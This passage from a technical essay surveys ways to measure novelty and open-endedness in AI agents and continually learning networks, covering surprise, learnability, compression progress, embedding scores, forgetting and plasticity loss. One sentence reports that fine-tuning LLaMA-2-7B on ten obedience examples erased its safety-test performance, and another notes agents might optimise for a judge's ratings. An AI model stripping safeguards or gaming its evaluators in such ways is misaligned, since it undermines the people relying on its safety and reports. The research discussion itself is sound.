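Even without these problems, using attractors would still mean choosing a unit. Two states are the same only if every recorded node matches, so the score depends on which nodes the investigator records. Suppose a network repeats a cycle of 4 states, and the investigator also records a few unconnected nodes that repeat every 3 steps. The combined cycle has 12 states, which triples its contribution to Ω, although the original network's behavior hasn't changed.

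Ω can register unexpected cycles because it does not require a list of attractors beforehand. López-Díaz and colleagues tested it on Boolean networks and cellular automata, and using it on AI agents would require further choices. If an agent's recorded state includes a clock or a growing log, the state never repeats, and Ω is zero whatever the agent does. An investigator would have to decide which parts of the state to ignore and which differences between states to overlook, and these are again decisions about identity.

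### Recording components in AI logs

An investigator can't know before the run which unit will matter, so it makes sense to choose several by then. For coding agents, these could be the source text of each tool, its behavior on a fixed set of inputs, its purposes, and the division of work between agents. A neural network has no named tools, so the units might be its internal features.

The identity rule should be precise enough for someone else to get the same counts from the same log. For source text, it should specify whether formatting changes matter and whether each version is compared with its predecessor or with the first member of the component. For behavior, it should list the test inputs and set a limit on how much the outputs may differ.

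The log should record how tools are used as well as which tools exist. For each tool call, it should include the agent, the task and the purpose. Researchers can then detect obsolete tools, new uses for existing tools and division of labor among agents, which a list of tools would not show.

Keeping the full code of every version also lets investigators recount the components later, using a unit that nobody had considered. A language model that reads the logs, like the one in *TerraLingua*, might suggest such units. Investigators should disclose any unit they chose after the run, because someone who tries enough units will probably find one that shows continuing novelty.

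Finally, the investigator should report whether the conclusion holds under each unit. In the two-tool example, the agent produced three new texts, no new behaviors and one new purpose after version 1. The claim that it innovates in every version holds only if the unit is source text. Which count matters most depends on the question. A programmer who must review every change would count texts, while someone checking whether the agent still does only what its users approved would count purposes.

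## Measuring novelty through an observer

An investigator can measure novelty by testing how well an observer who has followed a system so far predicts what it will produce next. Unlike counting components, this doesn't require a list of them, but the investigator has to choose the observer and what the observer should predict.

### Surprise and noise

The simplest score of this kind is surprise. If an observer gave an event probability p before it happened, its surprise in bits is

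surprise = −log₂ p

An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. An event that the observer thought impossible has infinite surprise, so a careful observer assigns every event a probability above zero.

Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to a coding agent adding a tool for consulting other agents in its next edit. If the agent does so, the surprise is 10 bits. A useless comment of twenty random letters scores 94 bits, and so does the hundredth such comment. Part of the gap arises because the observer is predicting only what kind of tool the agent adds, but every letter of the comment. Even if the observer predicts the exact text of every edit, an agent can raise its score indefinitely by writing longer random comments.

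A learner that seeks out whatever it predicts worst will get stuck watching television static. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, trace this problem to a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Learning reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the observer doesn't yet know, but it can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system.

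### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude noise by requiring that the observer also be able to learn. Their observer builds a model from artifacts 1 to t and uses it to predict a later artifact, T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is, and could be the surprise of artifact T. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

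novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The novelty condition holds the observer's model fixed as it was after artifact t, and requires that every later artifact be followed at some point by a less predictable one. The learnability condition holds the artifact fixed, and requires that it become more predictable as the observer sees more of the history.

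Hughes and colleagues compare the observer to a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers would make the later ones less surprising.

They then consider two noisy televisions. The first shows uniform random noise. The noise is learnable while the observer is still working out its distribution, but it fails the novelty condition because every frame comes from that same distribution. An observer who stops learning therefore expects the same loss on all later frames.

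Suppose the screen shows one of four patterns, each equally often, and the observer starts by giving the first pattern a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The average surprise is 2.19 bits. It falls toward 2 bits as the observer learns the true frequencies, and then stays there. A score based on surprise alone would remain at 2 bits, but the novelty condition is not met because it requires the loss to rise.

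The second television switches periodically to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise. Each switch may bring novelty, but the television fails the learnability condition because earlier channels give no information about later ones. If it switches every 100 frames, seeing frames 201 to 240 helps predict frame 250, but an observer who has seen 150 frames predicts frame 250 no better than one who has seen 50. If the channels are drawn independently from a fixed pool, the television also fails the novelty condition, because an observer who stops learning expects the same average loss on every channel after the current one.

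The learnability condition is hard for a real system to meet, because every additional artifact has to improve the prediction of every later one. A coding agent would fail if a single edit to its search tool gave no information about a later edit to its test writer. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the loss only has to fall with high probability. That allows for occasional chance exceptions, but an uninformative edit leaves the loss unchanged, so the agent would still fail. A practical test would probably have to compare histories that are many edits apart and average over many later edits.

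### Novelty that dwindles

Neither condition says how fast the loss must change. A system can therefore satisfy both while adding less and less novelty. Suppose the loss is

ℓ(t, T) = (1 − 1/T) × (1/2 + 1/(2t)), for t < T

The first factor rises with T, so later artifacts are always harder to predict. The second falls as t grows, so a longer history always makes artifacts easier to predict.

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 20 | Loss on artifact 200 | Loss on artifact 1,000 |
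|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9500 | 0.9950 | 0.9990 |
| 10 | 0.5225 | 0.5473 | 0.5495 |
| 100 | – | 0.5025 | 0.5045 |

An observer who stops learning after 10 artifacts has a loss of 0.5225 on artifact 20 and about 0.5495 on artifact 1,000. The loss never reaches 0.55, so all the artifacts after artifact 1,000 together raise it by less than 0.0006. An observer who keeps learning has learned from every artifact before the next one (t = T − 1), so the loss on the next artifact is always exactly 1/2.

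A dull device can produce these losses. It prints a series of numbers, each the sum of the same unknown constant and random noise with a variance of 1/2. From the second number on, it multiplies the sum by √(1 − 1/T) before printing it. An observer who knows the multipliers can divide them out, average the numbers so far, and predict a later number by multiplying that average by the later number's multiplier. The expected squared error is exactly the loss above. The device counts as open-ended, even though it is little more than the first noisy television with its contrast slowly rising toward a limit.

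Hughes and colleagues suggest that practical measurements might subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty from the loss. That doesn't help here, because the loss without the noise is (1 − 1/T)/(2t), which still meets both conditions.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) sets an even weaker requirement. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any point in time, it will still produce something new from that observer's perspective. The observer doesn't have to learn anything. A program that counts upward qualifies if the observer treats every number as new, although it fails the definition of Hughes and colleagues for an observer who has worked out the rule and can predict every number.

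Sigaud and colleagues regard counting as a trivial case. They suggest using a more demanding observer, or looking for new kinds of goals instead of more goals of the same kind. An agent that sets itself higher and higher running speeds as goals would then need to pursue something other than speed.

For a finite run, they propose plotting how many new goals an agent has found and extrapolating the curve. The agent fails if the total levels off and passes if it keeps growing, even logarithmically. With logarithmic growth, an agent might find 10 goals in its first thousand steps, 20 in its first million and 30 in its first billion. This curve would fail the 1998 criterion of Bedau and colleagues, because the total divided by time tends to zero.

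### Finite horizons in AI systems

Real observers also have limited time, so Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it remains open-ended up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. They put its horizon at about one month of training, when novelty starts to plateau because the range of tasks and the agent's neural network are both limited. They expect that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended if it were trained with ten times as much compute.

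This estimate is based on AdA's training results, not on a record of how well people predicted its abilities. A direct test would have to ask people for forecasts during training. It would also need a stopping rule, because any finite run contains an artifact that is harder to predict than all the others. The investigator could only check whether artifacts harder to predict than all earlier ones kept appearing.

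Hughes and colleagues also classify other AI systems by argument. They consider AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself, open-ended for human players. People improved by studying its play, but further training produced policies that could beat even players who had learned from earlier policies. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually has nothing left to learn. Hughes and colleagues accept that this argument weakens if developers keep retraining the model on new data or the model can combine ideas from its context.

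### Useful information at a steady rate

An agent could keep producing policies that are novel and learnable without getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this objection and propose a definition based on improvement. It applies to bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. The average reward depends on the action and on unknown facts about the environment, written θ. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as

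B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A that earn at least ρ on average

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment and the action, or how much the choice of action reveals about the environment. The bit-equivalent is therefore the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn ρ. With eight possible actions, it never exceeds 3 bits, because 3 bits are enough to identify the best action.

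An environment is open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent over the first T steps grow at least in proportion to T. For example, if the bit-equivalent of an agent's reward rises by 0.1 bits per step, the average is about 50 bits after 1,000 steps and 100 bits after 2,000.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that several classical bandits fail this test. With a finite number of actions, the bit-equivalent has a fixed ceiling. With infinitely many actions whose average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the average bit-equivalent can't exceed the logarithm of the number of steps T, about 20 bits after a million steps. A bandit can fail even if it gives the agent unlimited information. A single noiseless real-valued reward can contain infinitely many digits, but choosing among eight actions still takes at most 3 bits.

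They also construct an environment that passes, called the "insatiable linear bandit". It resembles an endless row of switches, and the agent can turn on any finite number of them at each step. Each switch changes the average reward by an unknown amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of switches help. An agent that knew a switch's effect would turn it on only if it helped, which would add about 0.083 to the average reward. That choice carries about 0.63 bits of information about the switch, and there are always more switches to learn about.

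Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a random guess about the environment that fits the evidence so far and takes the action that would be best if the guess were true. It fails here because infinitely many switches look helpful in any such guess, so no valid action is best. If the agent considers only the first M switches, its bit-equivalent can't exceed M bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it considers more switches over time on a suitable schedule, and that no agent's bit-equivalent can grow faster than linearly.

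In a variant of this bandit, every reward is either 0 or 1. The average reward can't exceed 1, so the gains must eventually shrink, but the variant is still open-ended because the agent always needs more information to get closer to 1. A chart of the agent's score would level off even while the agent kept acquiring useful information at a steady rate.

Requiring a steady rate of information would exclude the device that prints noisy numbers. If the observer initially expects the constant to follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the first thousand numbers provide about 5.5 bits of information about it, and the first million provide only about 10.5.

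However, the definition covers only bandits, whose rules stay the same whatever the agent does. It also requires a reward and a probability distribution over possible environments. The definition does not yet apply to an agent that edits its own code, because each edit changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. Zhu and Van Roy prove their results for simple environments and leave changing environments to future work.

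### Compression progress

Better prediction makes data easier to compress. Hughes and colleagues give a second version of their definition in which the loss is the number of bits the observer needs to encode an artifact. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber use compression to define what a learner should find interesting. They add the bits needed to describe the learner's model to the bits needed to describe its data with the model's help. Compression progress is how much this total falls after the learner takes in something new.

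Suppose an observer needs 40 bits to record each of an agent's 100 edits, or 4,000 bits in total. The observer then notices that every edit responds to the latest error message. Recording this rule takes 300 bits, but each edit now needs only 25, so the total falls to 2,800 bits, a compression progress of 1,200 bits. One hundred comments of 20 random letters each would take 9,400 bits to record. They are far more surprising than the edits, but they give no compression progress because no rule shortens them.

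Progress can be calculated only after learning, but a self-improving system must decide beforehand what to study. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future progress. They analyze it using Kʳ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the data x within r steps. With more steps, a shorter program may work, and each drop in length represents a breakthrough.

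Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of another drop shrinks exponentially as the gap since the last one grows. The expected progress also depends on prior assumptions about the data, and is greater under a prior that favors data with short programs. They report that experiments with three simple systems capable of universal computation confirmed these trends.

The theorem concerns extra computing time spent on fixed data, whereas a self-modifying agent can change its tools and collect new data. The theorem therefore doesn't justify expecting little further progress from such an agent after a long plateau. The agent working on the Heilbronn problem, for example, ended its plateau after revising its search procedure.

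### Embedding scores

To use any of these ideas on a real system, an investigator needs an observer that can process its output. For images, one option is a neural network that converts pictures and text into embeddings. ASAL, a method for automating the search for artificial life, uses such a network to find simulations whose images match a written prompt. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, extended it to ASAL++. They scored each frame by how far it was from the most similar earlier frame:

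score(T) = 1 − the highest similarity between frame T and any earlier frame

A frame with similarities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 to three earlier frames would score 0.05.

Baid and colleagues tested ASAL++ in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. After ASAL finds a simulation that matches the current prompt, a second model takes a video of it as input and generates the next prompt. They started from nine prompts, such as "a caterpillar", and ran eight rounds from each.

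In one version, each round aimed only at the newest prompt. The score averaged 0.052 and rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first and last simulations. It rose for seven of the nine starting prompts and fell for the other two. Baid and colleagues describe the gain as more than two standard deviations above zero. But with only nine prompts, a t-test on the published differences gives p ≈ 0.054, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the other version, each round aimed at all the prompts so far, and the gain was 0.002 ± 0.004, which is consistent with no gain.

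These scores measure novelty only within a single simulation, by comparing its frames. They therefore don't count the large changes in form from one round's simulations to the next, which occurred when each round aimed only at the newest prompt.

The score also depends on how often the investigator samples. Suppose each frame's embedding points 2 degrees away from the previous one, always turning in the same direction. After 45 frames, the embedding is at a right angle to the first one, so their similarity is zero. Yet every frame scores 0.0006 because it closely resembles the one before. If the investigator keeps only every tenth frame, each scores 0.06, about a hundred times as much, although the simulation hasn't changed.

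An embedding may help with noise. If it maps all pictures of static to nearly the same point, static gets a novelty score close to zero, whereas every frame would differ in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. But an important change also scores low if it barely affects the embedding. For example, altering one character can break a program but might hardly change the embedding of its text.

### Language models as observers

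A language model can act as an observer because it gives a probability to any text. An investigator could show it an agent's first t edits and calculate the surprise of edit T. Repeating this for many values of t and T would produce a table of losses like the one above, and the investigator could check whether the losses rise along the rows and fall down the columns. Longer edits tend to be more surprising because they contain more text, so the comparison should use edits of similar length.

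Alternatively, the investigator can ask the model to judge directly, as *TerraLingua* does when its AI Anthropologist interprets the agents' logs. The OMNI framework uses language models to judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that their training data has taught them what humans consider new and worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice but question how far it will generalize. What an AI system could usefully learn next may differ from what a person could. A language model also has no special insight into what it could still learn, and it may not recognize promising directions where people have no intuitions to imitate. That last doubt matters most for unanticipated changes, which may have no close precedent in human writing.

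Anyone who uses a judge's verdicts in place of human ones should first compare the two on the same kind of artifact. Percent agreement can mislead when novelty is rare. Suppose people call 10 of 100 edits novel. A judge that never calls anything novel agrees with them on 90 edits. Another judge calls 10 edits novel, including 6 of the 10 that people chose, and agrees with them on 92. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0 for the first judge and 0.56 for the second.

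The investigator should also measure how well people agree with one another, since a judge can't match all the raters when they disagree. An embedding score needs a similar check, for instance against people's rankings of the same frames. The judge's agreement with people may not last if agents start optimizing for the judge's ratings.

### The dispute over observer dependence

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how open-endedness depends on the observer. A mouse would find the designs novel but couldn't learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace could understand them but wouldn't find them novel. The system is open-ended only for an observer who finds the designs novel and can learn from them, such as a student of aerospace engineering.

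Whether a series seems open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone reading ever more advanced Wikipedia articles may find the series open-ended until they start forgetting the earlier ones, after which a longer history no longer helps. A language model that can process only a limited amount of text at once would have a similar problem with a long log.

One worry is that this dependence on an observer rules out any objective claim about a system. Hughes and colleagues connect this worry with arguments by Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros, and by Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham. Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes objective once the investigator fixes the observer, because anyone can then test how well it predicts the system. The investigator must also fix the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the real artifacts and assess invented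 ones.

They also suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree. This would happen if their predictions all came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to simpler ones.

The skeptics expect an open-ended system to outgrow any measure of it. Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, applies a simple model of open-endedness to itself and finds that this expands the concept. If the concept can expand, a measure based on its current version may become too narrow.

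An observer that keeps learning partly answers this objection, because its model changes along with the system. But its loss and the kind of data it sees stay fixed. If two agents start to split their work, with one searching and the other editing, an observer that predicts only the text of their tools will detect nothing new, however much it has learned. Solomonoff induction on the complete log could detect the new pattern, but it is uncomputable, so appealing to ideal observers doesn't help an investigator choose a practical one.

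An outside observer may also notice novelty that makes no difference within the system. *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2020) studies Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which replicators evolve alongside parasites. Stringmol's self-modifying code allowed the system to exploit some of the novelties that arose, while others were apparent only from outside. In a coding agent's log, the corresponding difference would be between a new tool that later versions use and a pattern that only the investigator notices.

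Hughes and colleagues seem right that a fixed observer makes comparisons possible. Two investigators who use the same observer and log can check each other's figures and determine which of two agents remained novel for longer. But the skeptics' objection still counts against calling a system open-ended without naming the observer. A plateau in measured novelty is also ambiguous, because either the system has stopped producing novelty or the observer can't detect the new kind. Scoring the same log with a second observer that predicts something else, such as which agent does which task, might show which explanation is right.

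## Tracking new and lost abilities in a network that keeps learning

An agent that changes only its code or memory leaves a log of named parts, but a neural network that keeps learning leaves only new values of its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its neurons influence one another. Treating each updated network as the child of the previous one would not help track these changes, because every parent would have exactly one child, diversity would always be 1, and every version would pass a persistence filter. A neutral shadow would not help either, because there is only one candidate to select.

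A list of stored examples can't replace a list of components. Some continual-learning methods keep old examples, but *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) notes that these methods use them mainly during training to calculate changes to the weights. The table compares three units that an investigator could count instead.

| Unit | Appears when | Disappears when | Main difficulty |
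|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | accuracy on a probe task reaches a threshold | accuracy falls below the threshold | someone has to write the probe task beforehand |
| Feature | a pattern of activity first occurs | the pattern no longer occurs | patterns from different times need matching |
| Neuron | it becomes active, or the training method resets it | it becomes inactive | it can change its function |

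A probe task is a fixed test that the researcher repeats during training. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that appears when the input contains something recognizable, such as words ending in "-ists".

Neurons are the easiest to identify because each keeps its position in the network. But they normally all exist throughout training, so in a network of 1,000 neurons, total activity based on age would rise by 1,000 units per step whatever the network learned.

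None of these units has parents, so a persistence filter would have to check whether the ability or feature itself was still present later, instead of looking for its descendants.

### The accuracy matrix and backward transfer

Researchers in continual learning usually track abilities with a task-accuracy matrix. Its entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task i. In this invented example, a network learns three tasks in order:

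| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Backward transfer summarizes how later training affected earlier tasks. With T tasks, it is

BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σⱼ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over j = 1 to T − 1

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks, measured from when the network first learned each one to the end of training. Accuracy fell by 0.30 on task 1 and by 0.05 on task 2, so backward transfer is (−0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = −0.175. A positive value would mean that later training had improved accuracy on the earlier tasks on average.

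The mean does not show how the losses are distributed. If task 1 had stayed at 0.90 and task 2 had fallen to 0.50, backward transfer would still be −0.175. The formula also does not use the 0.75 in the middle of the first column, so the result would be the same if task 1 had fallen to 0.20 and then recovered to 0.60.

### Presence thresholds

The investigator needs an accuracy threshold to record when abilities appear and go extinct. At a threshold of 0.70, ability 1 has gone extinct by the end of training, but at 0.55 the same network still has it.

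The threshold should take guessing into account. An accuracy of 0.55 is barely above chance on a task with two equally likely answers, but far above it on a task with ten.

Noise can also create false extinctions. Suppose an ability counts as present at an accuracy of 0.70, its true accuracy stays at exactly that level, and each test has 100 questions. The score would fall below 0.70 in almost half of the tests, so the ability would seem to vanish and return repeatedly. The investigator could instead record an appearance at 0.80 and an extinction only below 0.60. The unchanged ability's score would then cross either threshold in only about 3% of tests. Reporting the count under several pairs of thresholds would show whether the conclusion depends on them.

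### Forgotten abilities that come back

A large drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network has erased what it learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on statements about 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. They then trained it on data about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

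At each saved checkpoint, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the test answers, so a model that had lost those answers should have scored near zero. The checkpoint from the end of the new task still scored 96% after retraining. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model kept the knowledge but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply it to that kind of question.

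A network can sometimes recover a lost ability with very little retraining. Training the chat model LLaMA-2-7B on ten examples that made it more obedient reduced its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests then brought the score back to about 99%. A record based on accuracy alone would list this as the loss of one ability and the appearance of a new one.

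An ability can even return without retraining on old material. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as hometown, the two groups' answers came from different halves of the list of possible answers. The model then learned about 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily.

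Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift common to all the old facts. Suppose that, for someone in group A, the model gives the correct city a score of 5, another city in A's half 3, and each city in B's half 2. Learning that the new answers lie in B's half might add 4 to every score there. Those cities would then score 6 and beat the correct city, which would still beat the other city in A's half. If the shift disappears, the model gives the right answer again.

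In a simplified network, they traced the recovery to normalization, a step that keeps the overall size of the network's internal signals fixed. As a shared shift grows, the part of the signal that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so training reduces it. But changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline. In the language model, subtracting the shared part of the change in scores eliminated the collapse and left only this decline.

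The ability doesn't always return by itself. Palit and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about one billion parameters, on new facts and tested it on 422 facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When they were about real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer, recall never recovered. But even then, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. Without this intervention, most of the hidden facts would have looked permanently lost.

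The rate of forgetting also depends on how developers train the network. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model on its own generated text greatly reduced forgetting, if the model had enough capacity. Most of the experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so they provide less evidence about long sequences of tasks.

### Traces that speed up relearning

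Some traces of a lost ability are too weak to restore it but make it easier to relearn. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) measured this with 576 invented facts, such as which element belongs to a fictional place. One version of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the facts, while a control version saw the same names and answers but never in the correct pairings. Both versions then learned roughly 3,000 other facts before Zhou retaught the original ones.

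For each fact, Zhou averaged the gain in the log-odds of the correct answer after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The relearning savings are

S = mean over facts of (gain after learning the fact − gain in the control history)

The savings averaged 0.177 and were clearly positive in all three training runs. Facts the model had learned before needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control facts. That is about 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 updates that entirely new facts required, although this comparison used a separate set of facts. In a third training history, the model learned a wrong answer to the same question and showed no savings relative to the control, so practice with the question alone probably doesn't explain the result.

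However, the learned facts were only partly forgotten and still had an advantage when relearning began. The savings remained positive when Zhou adjusted for that advantage, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen after complete forgetting.

Speech recognition models that switched from one language to another came closer to complete forgetting in *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026). After a switch from German to French, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, compared with 25.4% when the speech input was shuffled. Yet these models relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. Most of the advantage came from the lowest layers, which process basic properties of sound.

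The low German score may overstate the loss. Plantinga and colleagues obtained it by connecting the part of the model that processes sound to the German word predictor saved before the switch. The old predictor might have failed because the format of its input had changed, even if that input still contained information about German.

Savings of 14% or 18% also mean that relearning still takes most of the original training, so they are evidence of traces rather than an intact ability. It therefore seems sensible to record separately the abilities that work now, those that brief retraining restores, and those that leave only faster relearning. Identifying the last category requires a control network that has never learned the ability, because a network may also learn a task quickly through experience with similar ones.

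The timing of the tests also matters. When Zhou tested at widely spaced checkpoints, the learned facts seemed to keep an advantage of at least 1.1 in log-odds over the control facts. More frequent tests showed that the advantage had earlier fallen as low as about 0.4. *FOREVER* (2026) found that forgetting in the language model Qwen3-0.6B was fastest soon after training on new tasks began. An investigator should therefore test most often just after the training data change.

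### Loss of plasticity

A network can keep its old abilities and still become worse at gaining new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training networks on a long series of image tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so falling accuracy on new tasks meant the network was learning less well. Standard networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs.

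A network's weights can keep changing while its performance collapses. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk in an unchanging environment. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. During the collapse, the weights kept growing and most of the neurons became dormant, so a measure of weight change would have shown continuing activity.

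Dohare and colleagues kept networks plastic with continual backpropagation, a training method that regularly resets a small fraction of little-used neurons to random weights. Counting each reset as a death and a birth would mainly reflect the reset rate, which is a setting of the method. If the method resets one neuron every 100 steps, the count will be ten births per 1,000 steps whether or not the new neurons learn anything. Counting only the new neurons that the network still uses some time later would be more informative.

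In 2024, Dohare and colleagues judged that a systematic study of large language models would be too expensive. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested smaller models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters outside the word-embedding table. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they never used to train the original.

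They measured the area under the curve of prediction error during the Vietnamese training, so a smaller area meant faster learning. After cycle k, the percentage change from the first cycle was

100 × (AUCₖ / AUC₁ − 1)

Learning started to worsen after the first cycle in the models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh in the model with 83 million. Larger models first benefited from the other languages, and in the largest model the area fell by more than 1.5% before it began to rise. The decline started later in larger models, but the delay grew less than in proportion to model size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues doubt that size alone can prevent it.

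The longest runs lasted 48 cycles and would have needed 240 billion tokens per language, but each language's training set had only 100 billion. Some text must have been repeated, which could have contributed to the later decline. Repetition is less likely to explain the early declines in the small models.

Whether a network has lost plasticity also depends on what it is compared with. *FIRE* (2026) found that a language model became worse at learning from new data as its initial training grew longer, but that resetting all its weights didn't improve on keeping them. The longer-trained model had lost plasticity compared with the same model after less training, but its initial training still made it a better starting point than random weights.

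These tests could help interpret a plateau in new abilities. The network may have lost plasticity, or its environment may offer nothing new to learn. Both may have contributed to AdA's plateau. If a copy of the network learns a task from outside that environment as quickly as before, the environment is the more likely cause.

### Matching features between checkpoints

Probe tasks can detect only abilities that someone thought to test. Investigators can look for changes in a network's features without a list of abilities, but they have to recognize the same feature at different checkpoints. A crosscoder matches features by using one dictionary for several checkpoints. It describes the checkpoints' activity on the same text as a sum of a few shared features, each with a separate direction in each checkpoint.

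For two checkpoints with activity x₁ and x₂, a common version minimizes

|x₁ − Σⱼ fⱼaⱼ|² + |x₂ − Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)

Here fⱼ is how strongly feature j responds to the text, and aⱼ and bⱼ are its directions in the earlier and later checkpoints. The first two terms penalize errors in reconstructing the activity. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. A feature appears to be new if aⱼ is close to zero and bⱼ is not.

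*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, a family of language models with saved training histories. One triplet was taken after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. For each feature, the study estimated how its effect on the model's output was divided among the checkpoints. A feature that responds to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its effect was largest at the first checkpoint. The study classified other features as specific to the second or third checkpoint.

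The study checked the reconstructions by substituting them for the model's original activity. This usually raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were further apart in training. The crosscoders for distant checkpoints also had more "dead" features, which are dictionary entries that never respond to anything and so should not be counted as features the model has lost.

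Some features look new only because of how the crosscoder is trained. Suppose that whenever a feature responds, it contributes 0.4 units of activity in the earlier checkpoint and 3 units in the later one. If no other feature is responding, the contribution that minimizes the crosscoder's loss is the true value minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, the crosscoder gives 0 for the earlier checkpoint and 2.5 for the later one, so the feature looks new even though it only became stronger. Comparing effects on the output wouldn't solve this, because a feature with an estimated contribution of zero also has an estimated effect of zero.

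The same penalty can also split one feature into two. If a feature's direction has length 2 in one checkpoint and 3 in the other, the penalty for a shared entry that responds with strength 1 is λ × (2 + 3) = 5λ. The penalties for two separate entries, one for each checkpoint, would be 2λ and 3λ, which also total 5λ. The crosscoder may therefore report one extinction and one birth when the feature has persisted. Limiting the number of entries that can respond at once would favor the shared entry, because it counts as one entry instead of two.

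Before calling a feature new, an investigator could train a simple classifier on the earlier checkpoint's activity to predict when the feature responds in the later one. If the classifier succeeds, the earlier checkpoint already contained the information, though perhaps in a form it didn't use.

### Keeping a persistence record

A persistence record would list when each ability or feature appeared, how long it lasted, and whether it returned. In this invented example, the average accuracy is 0.67 at every checkpoint:

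| Checkpoint | Arithmetic | Translation | Summarizing | Present at a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | arithmetic, translation |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | arithmetic, translation |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | translation, summarizing |
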